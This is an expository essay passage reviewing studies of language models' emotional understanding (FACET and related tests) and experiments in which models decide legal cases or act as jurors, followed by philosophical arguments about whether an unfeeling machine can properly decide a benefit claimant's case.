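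The rest of FACET has no answer key. Models reply to someone in distress, and a judge compares two replies at a time. Lv and colleagues report the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, with more points for beating a higher-rated opponent. In the usual version, a model rated *d* points above its opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

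FACET's ratings come from a related method that also takes account of how clearly a reply won, so this formula fits them only roughly. In English, Kimi K2 was 314 points ahead of GPT-5. A lead that size would normally mean winning 86% of the time, but Kimi K2 won nearly 99%, leaving out draws. The ratings also measure only how each model's replies compared with those of the other eight, so all nine models could be good or bad.

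These are the English results:

| Model | Hidden feelings | Crisis level | Average accuracy | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 72% | 57% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 64% | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 58% | 53% | 1,079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 31% | 57% | 50% | 1,080 |
| Grok 4 | 31% | 48% | 47% | 1,089 |
| Kimi K2 | 23% | 52% | 47% | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26% | 49% | 44% | 1,164 |
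| GLM-4.5 | 25% | 46% | 44% | 1,150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 42% | 40% | 891 |

GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but ranked eighth in conversation in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 had the lowest English score on hidden feelings but the highest conversation rating.

One Chinese example shows the kind of difference the judge found. A woman had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao Seed 1.6's reply identified that contrast as the most painful part. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered advice on communication and a list of solutions.

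The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was also being tested. It was not told which model had written each reply, and there is little sign that it rated its own replies too highly, since it came seventh in English. Lv and colleagues had compared its judgements with those of three psychology experts. Agreement was .64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower, at .57, for how natural a reply sounded, although the other candidate judges did worse.

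GPT-5 lost heavily on that quality. In English it came last for natural expression and for matching the user's tone, but second for helping people to regulate their feelings. The judge also followed counselling principles and marked down English replies of more than 300 words. A model with a low rating could still be useful to a claimant with a week left to appeal, who might well prefer a list of steps to a warm reply. But the ratings show that a model's skill at labelling feelings is a poor guide to how it will respond to them.

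### Longer conversations, faces and voices

Most of FACET's tasks require a single reply, but distress usually develops over a conversation. *AttuneBench* (2026) uses 200 real conversations between people and models, annotated for how the person's mood changed. Such a test can show whether a model detects that its last answer made someone feel worse and adjusts the next one.

FACET and the five earlier tests use only text. The GECo also includes a test of recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues left it out. They cite a 2018 review that already rated automatic recognition from video, audio and text as accurate as human recognition. General-purpose models have done less well. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models and people with pictures of faces, and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on some emotions but worse on others.

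Even a perfect score on a test of recognizing emotions in faces would not show that a machine can tell what people feel. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lisa Feldman Barrett and others showing that facial movements alone do not reliably reveal emotion. The correct answer in such a test is usually the label that other people gave the picture, so a system that matches those labels has learned how a person looks to observers, who may be wrong.

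### Does the person's gender change the answer?

Observers can also be biased. Herbert and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which people who watched the same baby's reactions tended to see anger if told it was a boy and fear if told it was a girl. A model trained on people's descriptions might learn the same bias. In a benefit office, it might label a father's letter hostile and a mother's identical letter frightened.

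To test for gender bias, Herbert and colleagues took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and swapped the gender in each. They then asked six models to choose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. They found little bias, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Only four of the 155 comparisons between men and women showed a difference at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance. None of the four involved GPT-5-mini.

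The method could have missed some bias because it compares only totals. If swapping the gender changed anger to fear in one caption and fear to anger in another, the totals would stay the same even though both answers had changed. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) found stereotyped answers when they gave models a situation and a gender and asked for an emotion. The risk may therefore depend on how an office words its request, and it would do better to test its own letters than to rely on either result.

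### From a test score to a decision

The evidence for machines is strongest for understanding emotions, one of the four branches of emotional intelligence. It is also strong for knowing how people can manage emotions, though FACET suggests that models do not always use this knowledge well in their replies. However, Herbert and colleagues note that models did substantially worse than people on EmoBench, a set of hand-written scenarios from 2024. The evidence for perceiving emotions is mixed, since models recognize openly expressed feelings better than hidden ones and their results with faces are uneven.

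The remaining branch, using emotions to help thinking, is largely untested. Lv and colleagues say FACET draws on all four branches, but none of its tasks requires a model to use a mood of its own. The scores therefore don't show whether understanding people requires feeling emotions.

The model scores in both main studies date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released more capable models. Newer models may do better, but FACET gives little reason to expect all these skills to improve together.

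A high score also means less for a machine than for a person. People with high scores tend to do better in emotionally demanding jobs, but that link depends on how skills occur together in people. Among the models that took FACET, skill at recognizing feelings often did not go with skill at responding well to them, so an employer could not infer one from the other as it might with a job applicant.

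The test questions are also easier than the official's decision in important ways. The test-taker knows what happened, and nobody loses money if the answer is wrong. For a question based on the late report, the test-taker might have to say what a woman most likely feels after her brother's death, and most of these models would probably answer correctly. They would not have to decide whether her letter is true or whether to waive the repayment.

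## How do language models decide cases about people?

Researchers have also given language models whole cases to decide, including two that US federal judges had decided in earlier experiments. Courts have a practical interest in the results. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving private disputes.

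### A war-crimes appeal

One of the two experiments did not originally involve computers. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The written arguments focused on one easily understood legal question.

The researchers gave some judges a case with a sympathetic defendant and others a case with an unsympathetic one, although the difference had no bearing on the legal question. They also varied the precedent, an earlier ruling on the same question, so that the lower court had followed it in some versions of the case and departed from it in others. This made four versions, and each judge decided one. The researchers could measure the effect of sympathy separately from that of precedent by comparing everyone who read about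 the sympathetic defendant with everyone who read about the unsympathetic one.

MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) reports that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to have the stronger effect.

Spamann and Kloehn also ran the experiment with law students. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared the decisions of the judges, the students and the model.

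| Who decided | Did precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes, strongly |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges had by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that even when GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

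The comparison depends on only 31 judges by Posner and Saran's count, or 32 by the original article's, so about eight judges decided each version. With groups that small, a modest effect of precedent could easily go unnoticed. Spamann and Kloehn also deliberately used a weak precedent, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law, and a model that followed it closely may have given it too much weight.

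Sympathy did not affect the decisions of GPT-4o or of the students, who presumably had ordinary feelings. A lack of feelings is therefore not the only possible explanation for GPT-4o's result. The way a person or a model approaches a legal problem can also produce it.

### A car accident with links to two states

The other experiment, in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), used a more ordinary dispute. It gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The case had links to Kansas and Nebraska, and the judges had to work out which state's law applied. The researchers varied the state where the court sat, the case's links to the two states, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Seven or eight judges decided each of the eight resulting versions.

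The court's location mattered because some judges had to apply a rule and others a standard. Suppose two Nebraska residents crash their cars into each other in Kansas. Under the older rule, the law of the place of the accident applies, which here is Kansas law. The judge has to find out where the cars collided, and anyone can check whether the judge got it right.

Under the modern standard, the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. She has to weigh the place of the accident against other links, such as the drivers' shared home, which would normally favour Nebraska in an argument over damages. But if she considered all the links and chose Kansas, she would not have made the same kind of mistake as a judge who misread a map.

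Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no sign that judges favoured the more sympathetic party. This result differs from the war-crimes case, so we can't judge from either experiment alone how much sympathy affects judges in general.

Other influences did appear. Klerman and Spamann (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), a later account of the experiment, adds that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would have required. They may have done so out of habit or because they found the place of the accident the most important link.

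In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard, but some of the other models did. The human judges reached inconsistent results. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the expected legal answer as an error, but they acknowledged that a departure under a standard may be a legitimate use of the judge's discretion.

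So the perfect score is most convincing for the rule. For the standard, it shows that GPT-5 always chose the answer the researchers thought the law favoured. The original experiment had also been in print for years, so GPT-5's training text may have included discussions of it. Federal judges have law clerks who research such technical questions, so the experiment tested judges on work they often delegate.

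### Mistakes, judgement or the official story?

These results could mean that the judges were wrong. In the war-crimes case, the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, and a defendant should not lose an appeal because he is hard to like. Posner also said in his lecture that some judges in the accident case made plain factual or legal mistakes. If such mistakes explain most of the gap between the judges and the model, a model that avoids them would be an improvement.

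Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness in these results "is actually a strength" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025), because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Aristotle defended equity on the same grounds. To support this view, Posner noted that students also apply the law rigidly, and asked in the lecture whether his audience would want law students to be judges.

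Most people would not, but experienced judges may be better than students for reasons unrelated to sympathy, such as their practice in running hearings and testing weak evidence. The war-crimes experiment also gives little support to the idea that the judges were avoiding a bad outcome, because the researchers changed only how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The accident case is a better example, since the judges who awarded full compensation may have thought it unjust to leave an injured person short of money. However, a general tendency to favour plaintiffs would lead to the same awards.

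Posner attributes the models' behavior to their learning law largely from judicial opinions. In these opinions, judges justify their decisions with rules and precedents, which he calls the "official story". If a judge decided partly out of sympathy but explained the result with a precedent, a model that learned from her opinion would learn to cite the precedent and miss the sympathy.

This is plausible, but judicial opinions also contain the facts and outcome of each case. If sympathetic defendants won more often than the stated law would predict, a model could in principle learn that pattern too. Models are also trained on novels, letters and newspapers, which describe many injustices caused by rules.

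A larger study suggests that language models can decide by rules or by justice but do not combine them. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which the rule conflicted with a just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just.

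Katz and Zamir also tried some of the prompts that had failed in *Judge AI*. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or asking them to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. A single instruction made the models abandon the rules altogether, which counts against the claim in Posner and Saran's summary that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. But the researchers could not get the models to make a decision that gave some weight to each side.

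That finding is worrying for the claimant whose earnings report was late. If an office told a model to apply the reporting rule, it might reclaim her payment without considering her brother's death, and if the office told it to be fair, it might excuse people the rule was meant to catch. However, her case differs from these experiments because the law already allows the official to waive the rule for good reason, so a model that followed the law strictly would have to decide whether a bereavement is a good reason. In *Judge AI*, sympathy was legally irrelevant by design, so the result cannot show how a model would weigh a hardship that the law requires it to consider.

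The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, which Katz and Zamir consider generally good, despite some drawbacks. Two claimants with the same story would more often get the same decision. But if a model gave too little weight to bereavement, it would do so for every bereaved claimant, while a harsh official affects only the people whose cases she decides.

Some critics think the main problem would remain even if a model balanced law and justice as judges do. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement. If they are right, an office that lets a model decide what counts as a "good reason" still exercises discretion when it chooses the model and writes the instructions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to the grounds of the decision. He argues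 that even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would do, its prediction would come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Better test results would not answer this objection, since he grants that the predictions could be accurate.

### Simulated jurors

Emotional appeals appear to affect models in a large set of simulated trials, although the much smaller legal experiments might suggest they have no effect. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how 20 models playing American jurors reacted to a defendant's statement.

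GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases with debatable verdicts, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. In one, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight. Her statement says that he had been threatening her for weeks, that she feared for her child, and that she is deeply sorry. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Each model then played twelve jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided each case with and without the defendant's statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions in total, somewhat fewer than the full design would produce.

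An expert had rated the seriousness of every possible verdict from 0, for not guilty, to 15. Wu subtracted the rating of the verdict with the statement from the rating without it, so a positive number means that the statement helped the defendant. If a juror moved from a verdict rated 9 to one rated 6, for example, the effect was +3. Results for five of the models show the range:

| Model | Average effect | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
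|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14% | 9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

Most verdicts stayed the same, and the average effects were small on a 15-point scale. But the statement made the average verdict harsher with 15 of the 20 models. Wu compares this with research on human juries, which has found that showing emotion or remorse can backfire.

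Besides expressing emotion, the statements gave the jurors information, and sometimes a confession. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without his statement but convicted him with it, and gave "his own admission" as one of the reasons. An unemotional statement admitting the same facts might have hurt his case as much.

Wu tried to separate these influences by having the lawyer rate each statement for emotional force and for remorse. A modest majority of the models gave milder verdicts when statements were more emotional, but some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave harsher ones. Remorse had no clear effect on the verdicts of half the models. It helped defendants with DeepSeek V4 and the Gemini models, and hurt them with Grok 4.3.

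The match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more than either alone. Wu scored jurors from −5, for the most conservative, to +5, for the most liberal, and scored defendants on a similar scale according to which jurors were likely to sympathize with them. The match is the product of the two scores, so a defendant at +4 has a match of +12 with a liberal juror at +3 and −12 with a conservative juror at −3. With most of the models, a higher match made the statement more helpful to the defendant. Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones throughout.

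A claimant should not have to worry that her letter will persuade only officials who share her politics. But Wu told each model to play a person with particular politics, and a model that did this well would show that person's prejudices. The result is therefore better evidence of what models have learned about jurors than of how they would decide without a role. Wu also did not simulate jury deliberation, which might reduce some of these differences.

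### Victims, doctors and famous companies

Prejudice can also appear when nobody assigns the model a character. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) tested whether irrelevant details known to influence people also influence five models. Liu gave each model the same short case with one detail changed, and averaged ten usable answers for each version.

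One test concerned the "virtuous victim" effect, people's tendency to think better of someone's character because she has suffered a wrong. A student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version of the story and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both. In an earlier experiment with a similar story, people rated the victim's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when she had been wronged. DeepSeek V3.1's ratings rose by the same amount, and the other four models' ratings rose more, by up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

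The other tests concerned prestige. In research on people, participants made famous companies pay three times as much as ordinary ones for the same discrimination, and the models made them pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much. People also gave a high-status offender a sentence about eight months longer for the same crime. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about 13 months more than a receptionist, but in three other models the two sentences differed by about three months or less, and two of those models gave the doctor the shorter one. When an expert witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence changed by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for people.

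Liu concludes that the models were modestly less biased than people about prestige and more biased in favour of victims. The human figures came from other experiments with different wording, so small differences mean little. The models' answers also varied widely between attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards for the same discrimination ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The choice-of-law study found steady formalism instead, but a legal question with two possible answers allows much less variation than one about a sum of money.

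Liu also reports that, unlike people, the models did not rate an assault victim lower if she had agreed to some intimacy before she wanted to stop. The evidence for this is thin. Only the two ChatGPT models rated both the victim who had agreed at first and the one who had not, because the other models refused at least one of the questions. Both ChatGPT models gave each victim the maximum rating of 9, so the scale may have hidden a difference.

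### Punishing unfairness

In one experiment, models appeared to respond to unfairness more emotionally than people did. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with ten points and no stake in the division can give up between zero and nine points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Before choosing, the observer rates how pleasant or unpleasant the division made them feel, from −100 to +100, and how strongly they felt it.

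The main study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, played by four models that were given different descriptions of a person. The odds that o3-mini would punish a division were almost 12 times a person's. If a person would punish a division 20% of the time, o3-mini would punish it about 75% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were about 45 times a person's.

People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped when a division was even slightly unequal, such as 16 points to 14, and stayed high as inequality grew. The price also affected the models' decisions less. In a statistical model that predicted who would punish, the price accounted for about 31% of the prediction for people and between 11% and 28% for the four language models. Reported pleasantness accounted for about 21% for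 people and more than 40% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

In another study, Liu and colleagues left out the question about feelings. Both people and models then punished less, and the difference was larger for three of the four models than for people. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

This is causal evidence that *asking* about emotion changes a model's decision, but the change could have an ordinary cause. What a model writes next depends on what it has already written. If it has just reported −80 for an unfair division, punishment is the consistent thing to write next, whether or not an internal state resembling anger produced the number. Giving up points to punish may have mattered less to the models because they had no use for the points they saved. The models were also old or small by current standards. GPT-3.5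 reported unpleasant feelings even after equal divisions, and it punished more often when doing so meant giving up more points.

If newer models behave like this, an office would need to be careful about asking a model how it feels about a late report before asking what to do, because the question might make the decision harsher without adding any facts.

### Deciding whom to trust

Officials also have to decide whether to believe people. TechRadar's *'They are not human'* describes a Hebrew University study that compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI systems with decisions by about 1,000 people. The five scenarios included lending to a small-business owner, trusting a babysitter, rating a boss and giving money to a charity's founder.

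People and AI systems both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned. But people formed an overall impression, whereas the AI systems assessed each quality more separately. The AI systems' judgements also showed systematic biases.

Treating qualities separately doesn't necessarily make a decision worse. Meehl's formulas did roughly the same, and they usually matched or beat the experts. But one quality sometimes changes the meaning of another. Great competence in a babysitter is reassuring if the babysitter is honest but alarming otherwise. A claimant's detailed account of a funeral could suggest honesty or careful invention, depending on what else is in the file. The study compared machines' judgments with people's trust and didn't measure whether that trust was deserved, so we can't tell from it which method is better at spotting a liar.

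### From invented cases to real ones

These experiments had different results on whether emotion affects models, partly because the researchers gave the models different tasks. GPT-4o ignored sympathy when asked to decide a legal question. Models that played jurors sometimes changed their verdicts after an emotional statement, and models that first reported a feeling usually acted in line with it. Katz and Zamir got opposite decisions from the same models by changing the instruction. An office that wanted to know how a model treats grief would therefore have to test the model with the exact instructions the office planned to use.

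It would also have to test the exact model. In Wu's trials, the same statements helped defendants with one model and hurt them with another. Models can also differ widely when nobody is upset. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal, if the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A claimant's result could depend on which supplier the office chose, or on an update she was never told about.

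Most of these studies used invented people, and the war-crimes appeal was an altered version of a real one. The models read written summaries of what had happened, whereas an official may have to find out by telephoning the claimant or asking for a death certificate. No study gave models a large set of real files, compared their decisions with those of several experienced officials, and followed what happened to the people affected. Without such a study, nobody knows how often a model would stop a bereaved person's money when a good official would not, or how many undeserving claimants it would approve if the office told it to be kind.

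## Does it matter if the machine feels nothing?

Suppose an office runs the missing study on its own files, comparing a language model with its best officials for several years. The model waives and enforces the reporting rule in the same cases as they do, including unusual ones. Nobody has shown this for any model, but supposing it removes every objection about mistakes. Some philosophers, psychologists and lawyers would still object that the model would not understand the bereaved claimant, would not care about her, or would lack the right reasons or the right position to decide her case.

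### Understanding grief without feeling it

In 2022 the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles of principle, which better engineering cannot remove, because a machine has no lived experience of emotion. In the benefit office, the argument would run:

1. Deciding the claimant's case properly requires understanding her grief.
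2. Only someone who can feel grief, or something close to it, can understand it.
3. A language model feels nothing.
4. Therefore a language model cannot decide her case properly, even if its decision matches a good official's.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, describes the kind of empathy that such arguments refer to. An empathizer must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion in that situation. She must have the feeling only because the other person has it, and it must suit the other's situation better than her own. Two parents who are both delighted by their child's progress are therefore sharing joy, not empathizing. She must also be at least dimly aware that the feeling is about someone else. A child who cries because another child is crying has only caught the feeling, without this awareness.

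An official whose own brother is alive can meet these conditions if she feels a pang of grief at the letter and knows whose grief it is. Misselhorn argues that a computer cannot, because it can recognize emotions and imitate a response but does not know what it is like to feel anything. She compares it to the popular idea of a psychopath, who reads people accurately in order to manipulate them, except that designers choose the machine's aims. Clinical findings on psychopathy are mixed, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about manipulation than as evidence that an unfeeling system would decide badly.

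Others think this definition is too strict. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Saying that a machine cannot be empathic because it cannot feel applies a stricter standard than health care normally uses. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* partly supports this view. It predicts that machines will do well at recognizing emotions, but adds that they neither share feelings nor care about the patient, so a reply that seems to share someone's sorrow is untruthful.

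The abilities a decision requires depend on the decision, not on how empathy is defined. Schaich Borg and Read, in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), suggest that different uses of empathic AI call for different sets of abilities. A companion for a lonely person may need abilities that a claims officer does not. Someone who has never been bereaved can learn what an official needs to know to decide about the late report: that newly bereaved people lose track of deadlines, that funerals take up time, and that losing a month's money would hurt this claimant badly.

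People often have to make decisions about experiences they have never had. An only child may decide the case of a woman whose brother has died. Judges who have never been in prison sentence people to it, and male doctors treat women in labour. We don't usually think this disqualifies them, because they can listen to people who have had the experience.

The critic can answer that the only child has lost somebody or something else, perhaps a grandparent or a friend, and can work outwards from that, while a language model has no such experience to start from. This difference is real, but it is hard to say how much it matters. Requiring a close experience would also rule out many officials. If a distant one is enough, most of the understanding must come from description and inference, which a model can also use.

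A defender of the perceptual view of emotions would add that someone who has never felt a loss may give it the wrong weight. But we have assumed that the model weighs losses correctly, so its lack of understanding would have to matter for some other reason.

Misselhorn thinks that people who suffer have a moral claim to the attention of someone who can really understand them, and that giving them a machine instead treats them as objects. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about patients. Misselhorn is writing about care and psychotherapy, where attention is a large part of what the patient came for, while the claimant has asked an office not to take back her money. Misselhorn also allows that empathy may not be strictly necessary for morality.

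### Caring how the case turns out

Brian Cantwell Smith, a professor at the University of Toronto, makes a different objection in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning, which is computers' ability to calculate, from judgement, which the University of Toronto summarizes as dispassionate, deliberative thought based on ethical commitment and responsible action. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, computers don't "give a damn", a phrase Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

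His argument has three steps. Judging a case means being committed to getting it right, not only producing an answer. Nobody can be committed to getting something right if the result means nothing to them. No result means anything to a computer, so a computer can reckon but not judge.

Smith calls judgement dispassionate, so he needs the official to care whether she gets the case right, not to grieve with the claimant. An official who cares will phone when the letter leaves something out and go back to a file she closed too quickly. She resembles Seneca's calm but merciful judge more than Misselhorn's empathizer.

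Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, used Smith's distinction in 2026 to argue against machine jurors. One of her examples is the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge tries a man for murdering his wife. He has 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. Chakravarti objects that a score like this measures only how much doubt there is. Jurors also have to ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too weak to convict. She thinks they do this well partly because the thought of punishing an innocent person weighs on them.

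A developer could meet part of this objection by having a model list what it is unsure of and which facts would settle the matter. The weight that jurors feel is harder to supply, but it is not purely a benefit. Chakravarti cites the legal historian James Whitman, who found that Christian jurors in the Middle Ages were afraid to judge and punish because they thought these tasks belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading the responsibility among twelve people. If so, the law has long eased the jurors' burden even while relying on it.

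In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) argues that empathy takes effort, so people who offer it to someone show that that particular person matters to them. A machine makes no such effort, so its response doesn't show this. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy also helps people judge how close a relationship is and what commitment to expect in future, and that it is less informative when it takes little effort or is automated.

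This is a good account of why a friend's sympathy is worth more than a program's, but it fits a public office less well. The claimant does not expect friendship from the official, and other claimants could reasonably complain if the official treated her as uniquely important. Batson's participants did roughly that when they moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) defends machine empathy by considering how its expressions make people feel. It argues that these expressions could improve human welfare, despite serious pitfalls, and that AI can simulate empathy without the biases people have. Paul Bloom, a co-author, bases his own case against empathy largely on those biases. But the paper is about comforting people, not deciding their cases, and its claim about bias looks weakest when applied to decisions. In Liu's tests,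 most of the models favoured victims more than people did.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh extends this kind of reply to courts. He proposes that a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same cases, and that a panel of experts compare the results without knowing who wrote which. He considers the program good enough for the job if it does at least as well as the average judge. The panel can look for whatever qualities it values, including compassion. Volokh grants that people may never want to call a machine compassionate, but he thinks a judge need not be compassionate as long as the judgments are.

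If caring matters only because it leads to good decisions, this reply succeeds, at least under our supposition. In practice, Volokh's test would miss a good deal, because its main criterion is whether a written decision persuades the panel. A well-written refusal could persuade readers who don't know that a phone call would have revealed a sick mother. He treats fact-finding separately for this sort of reason, but benefit cases often depend mostly on the facts.

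Another response is to give machines something to care about. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), who include Antonio Damasio, warn that building only the cognitive side of empathy promotes "sociopathic behaviors". They recommend AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. This would answer the complaint that a computer has nothing at stake, but a machine could have something at stake without caring about anyone else. An official who is afraid of losing her job, for example, may refuse every doubtful waiver to protect herself.

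### Deciding for the right reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi illustrates his objection to AI judges with a court that orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, a human judge might cite a rule or a precedent. But suppose the judge is a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. An honest Martian would answer that the particles were arranged so that a human court's printer would have produced this order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away. The Martian has explained where the order came from, but not why Tom *ought* to pay. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying she had missed lunch would also have given a cause but no justification.

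The argument has two main premises. A legal decision must rest on something that could justify it, such as a rule or a value. AI systems that learn from data base their decisions on correlations, which cannot justify them however accurate the results are.

Volokh anticipated this problem by asking only that a program give persuasive reasons for its decision, not that it report how it reached the decision. He says people are often in a similar position. A judge, for example, may not really know why she believed one witness over another, because her brain reaches a conclusion first and she then looks for a persuasive explanation.

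Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons added afterwards do not change what a decision was based on. Even a bystander could think of a justification for the Martian's order. He also argues that in many cases nobody knows in advance which outcome is right, and that people accept the result partly because the court reached it by considering reasons. This applies to the late report, where a waiver and a refusal might both be defensible. He says an office that had a person reconsider every decision from the beginning would not need the machine.

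Ebrahimi Afrouzi's weakest point is the claim that a system trained to predict can only correlate. He defends human judges by arguing that conscious reasoning can justify a decision even though the brain chemistry it depends on cannot. A defender of machines may say the same about a model and the arithmetic inside it. To predict what a good official would write about thousands of different letters, a model might have to represent and use the considerations that influence her. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the comparison because he thinks an algorithm reduces to the activity of its circuits in a way that human reasoning does not reduce to the brain. But what a given model computes is partly an empirical question, and we can't answer it just by noting that the model learned from data.

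Even if Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that machines lack something, it is not emotion, since he says his argument would hold if they became conscious. His test also sets a very low standard for people. An official who stops the claimant's payment "because the report was late" passes it by giving a reason of the right kind, even if she never considers the funeral. The test therefore gives little support to someone who objects to machines because they lack compassion. Juries are a further difficulty, since they give no reasons at all. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests some answers, such as treating a jury's task as finding facts, but admits he is not sure these answers work.

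### Standing in the claimant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to outperform people eventually, so they base their objection on democratic equality, which would still apply then. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves, so that the two could meaningfully change places. A juror may one day be a defendant, and she judges with that in mind. A computer cannot stand trial or go to prison, so they conclude that it should not sit on a jury. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

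Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected this idea with mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that the possibility of changing places makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

The benefit official could lose a brother, or her job, and find herself writing a similar letter. The chance may be small, and for a wealthy judge hearing an eviction case it may be close to zero. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that they are describing how citizens stand towards one another, not how likely a particular misfortune is. But the less likely decision-makers are to change places with the people they judge, the harder it is to believe that they have that possibility in mind.

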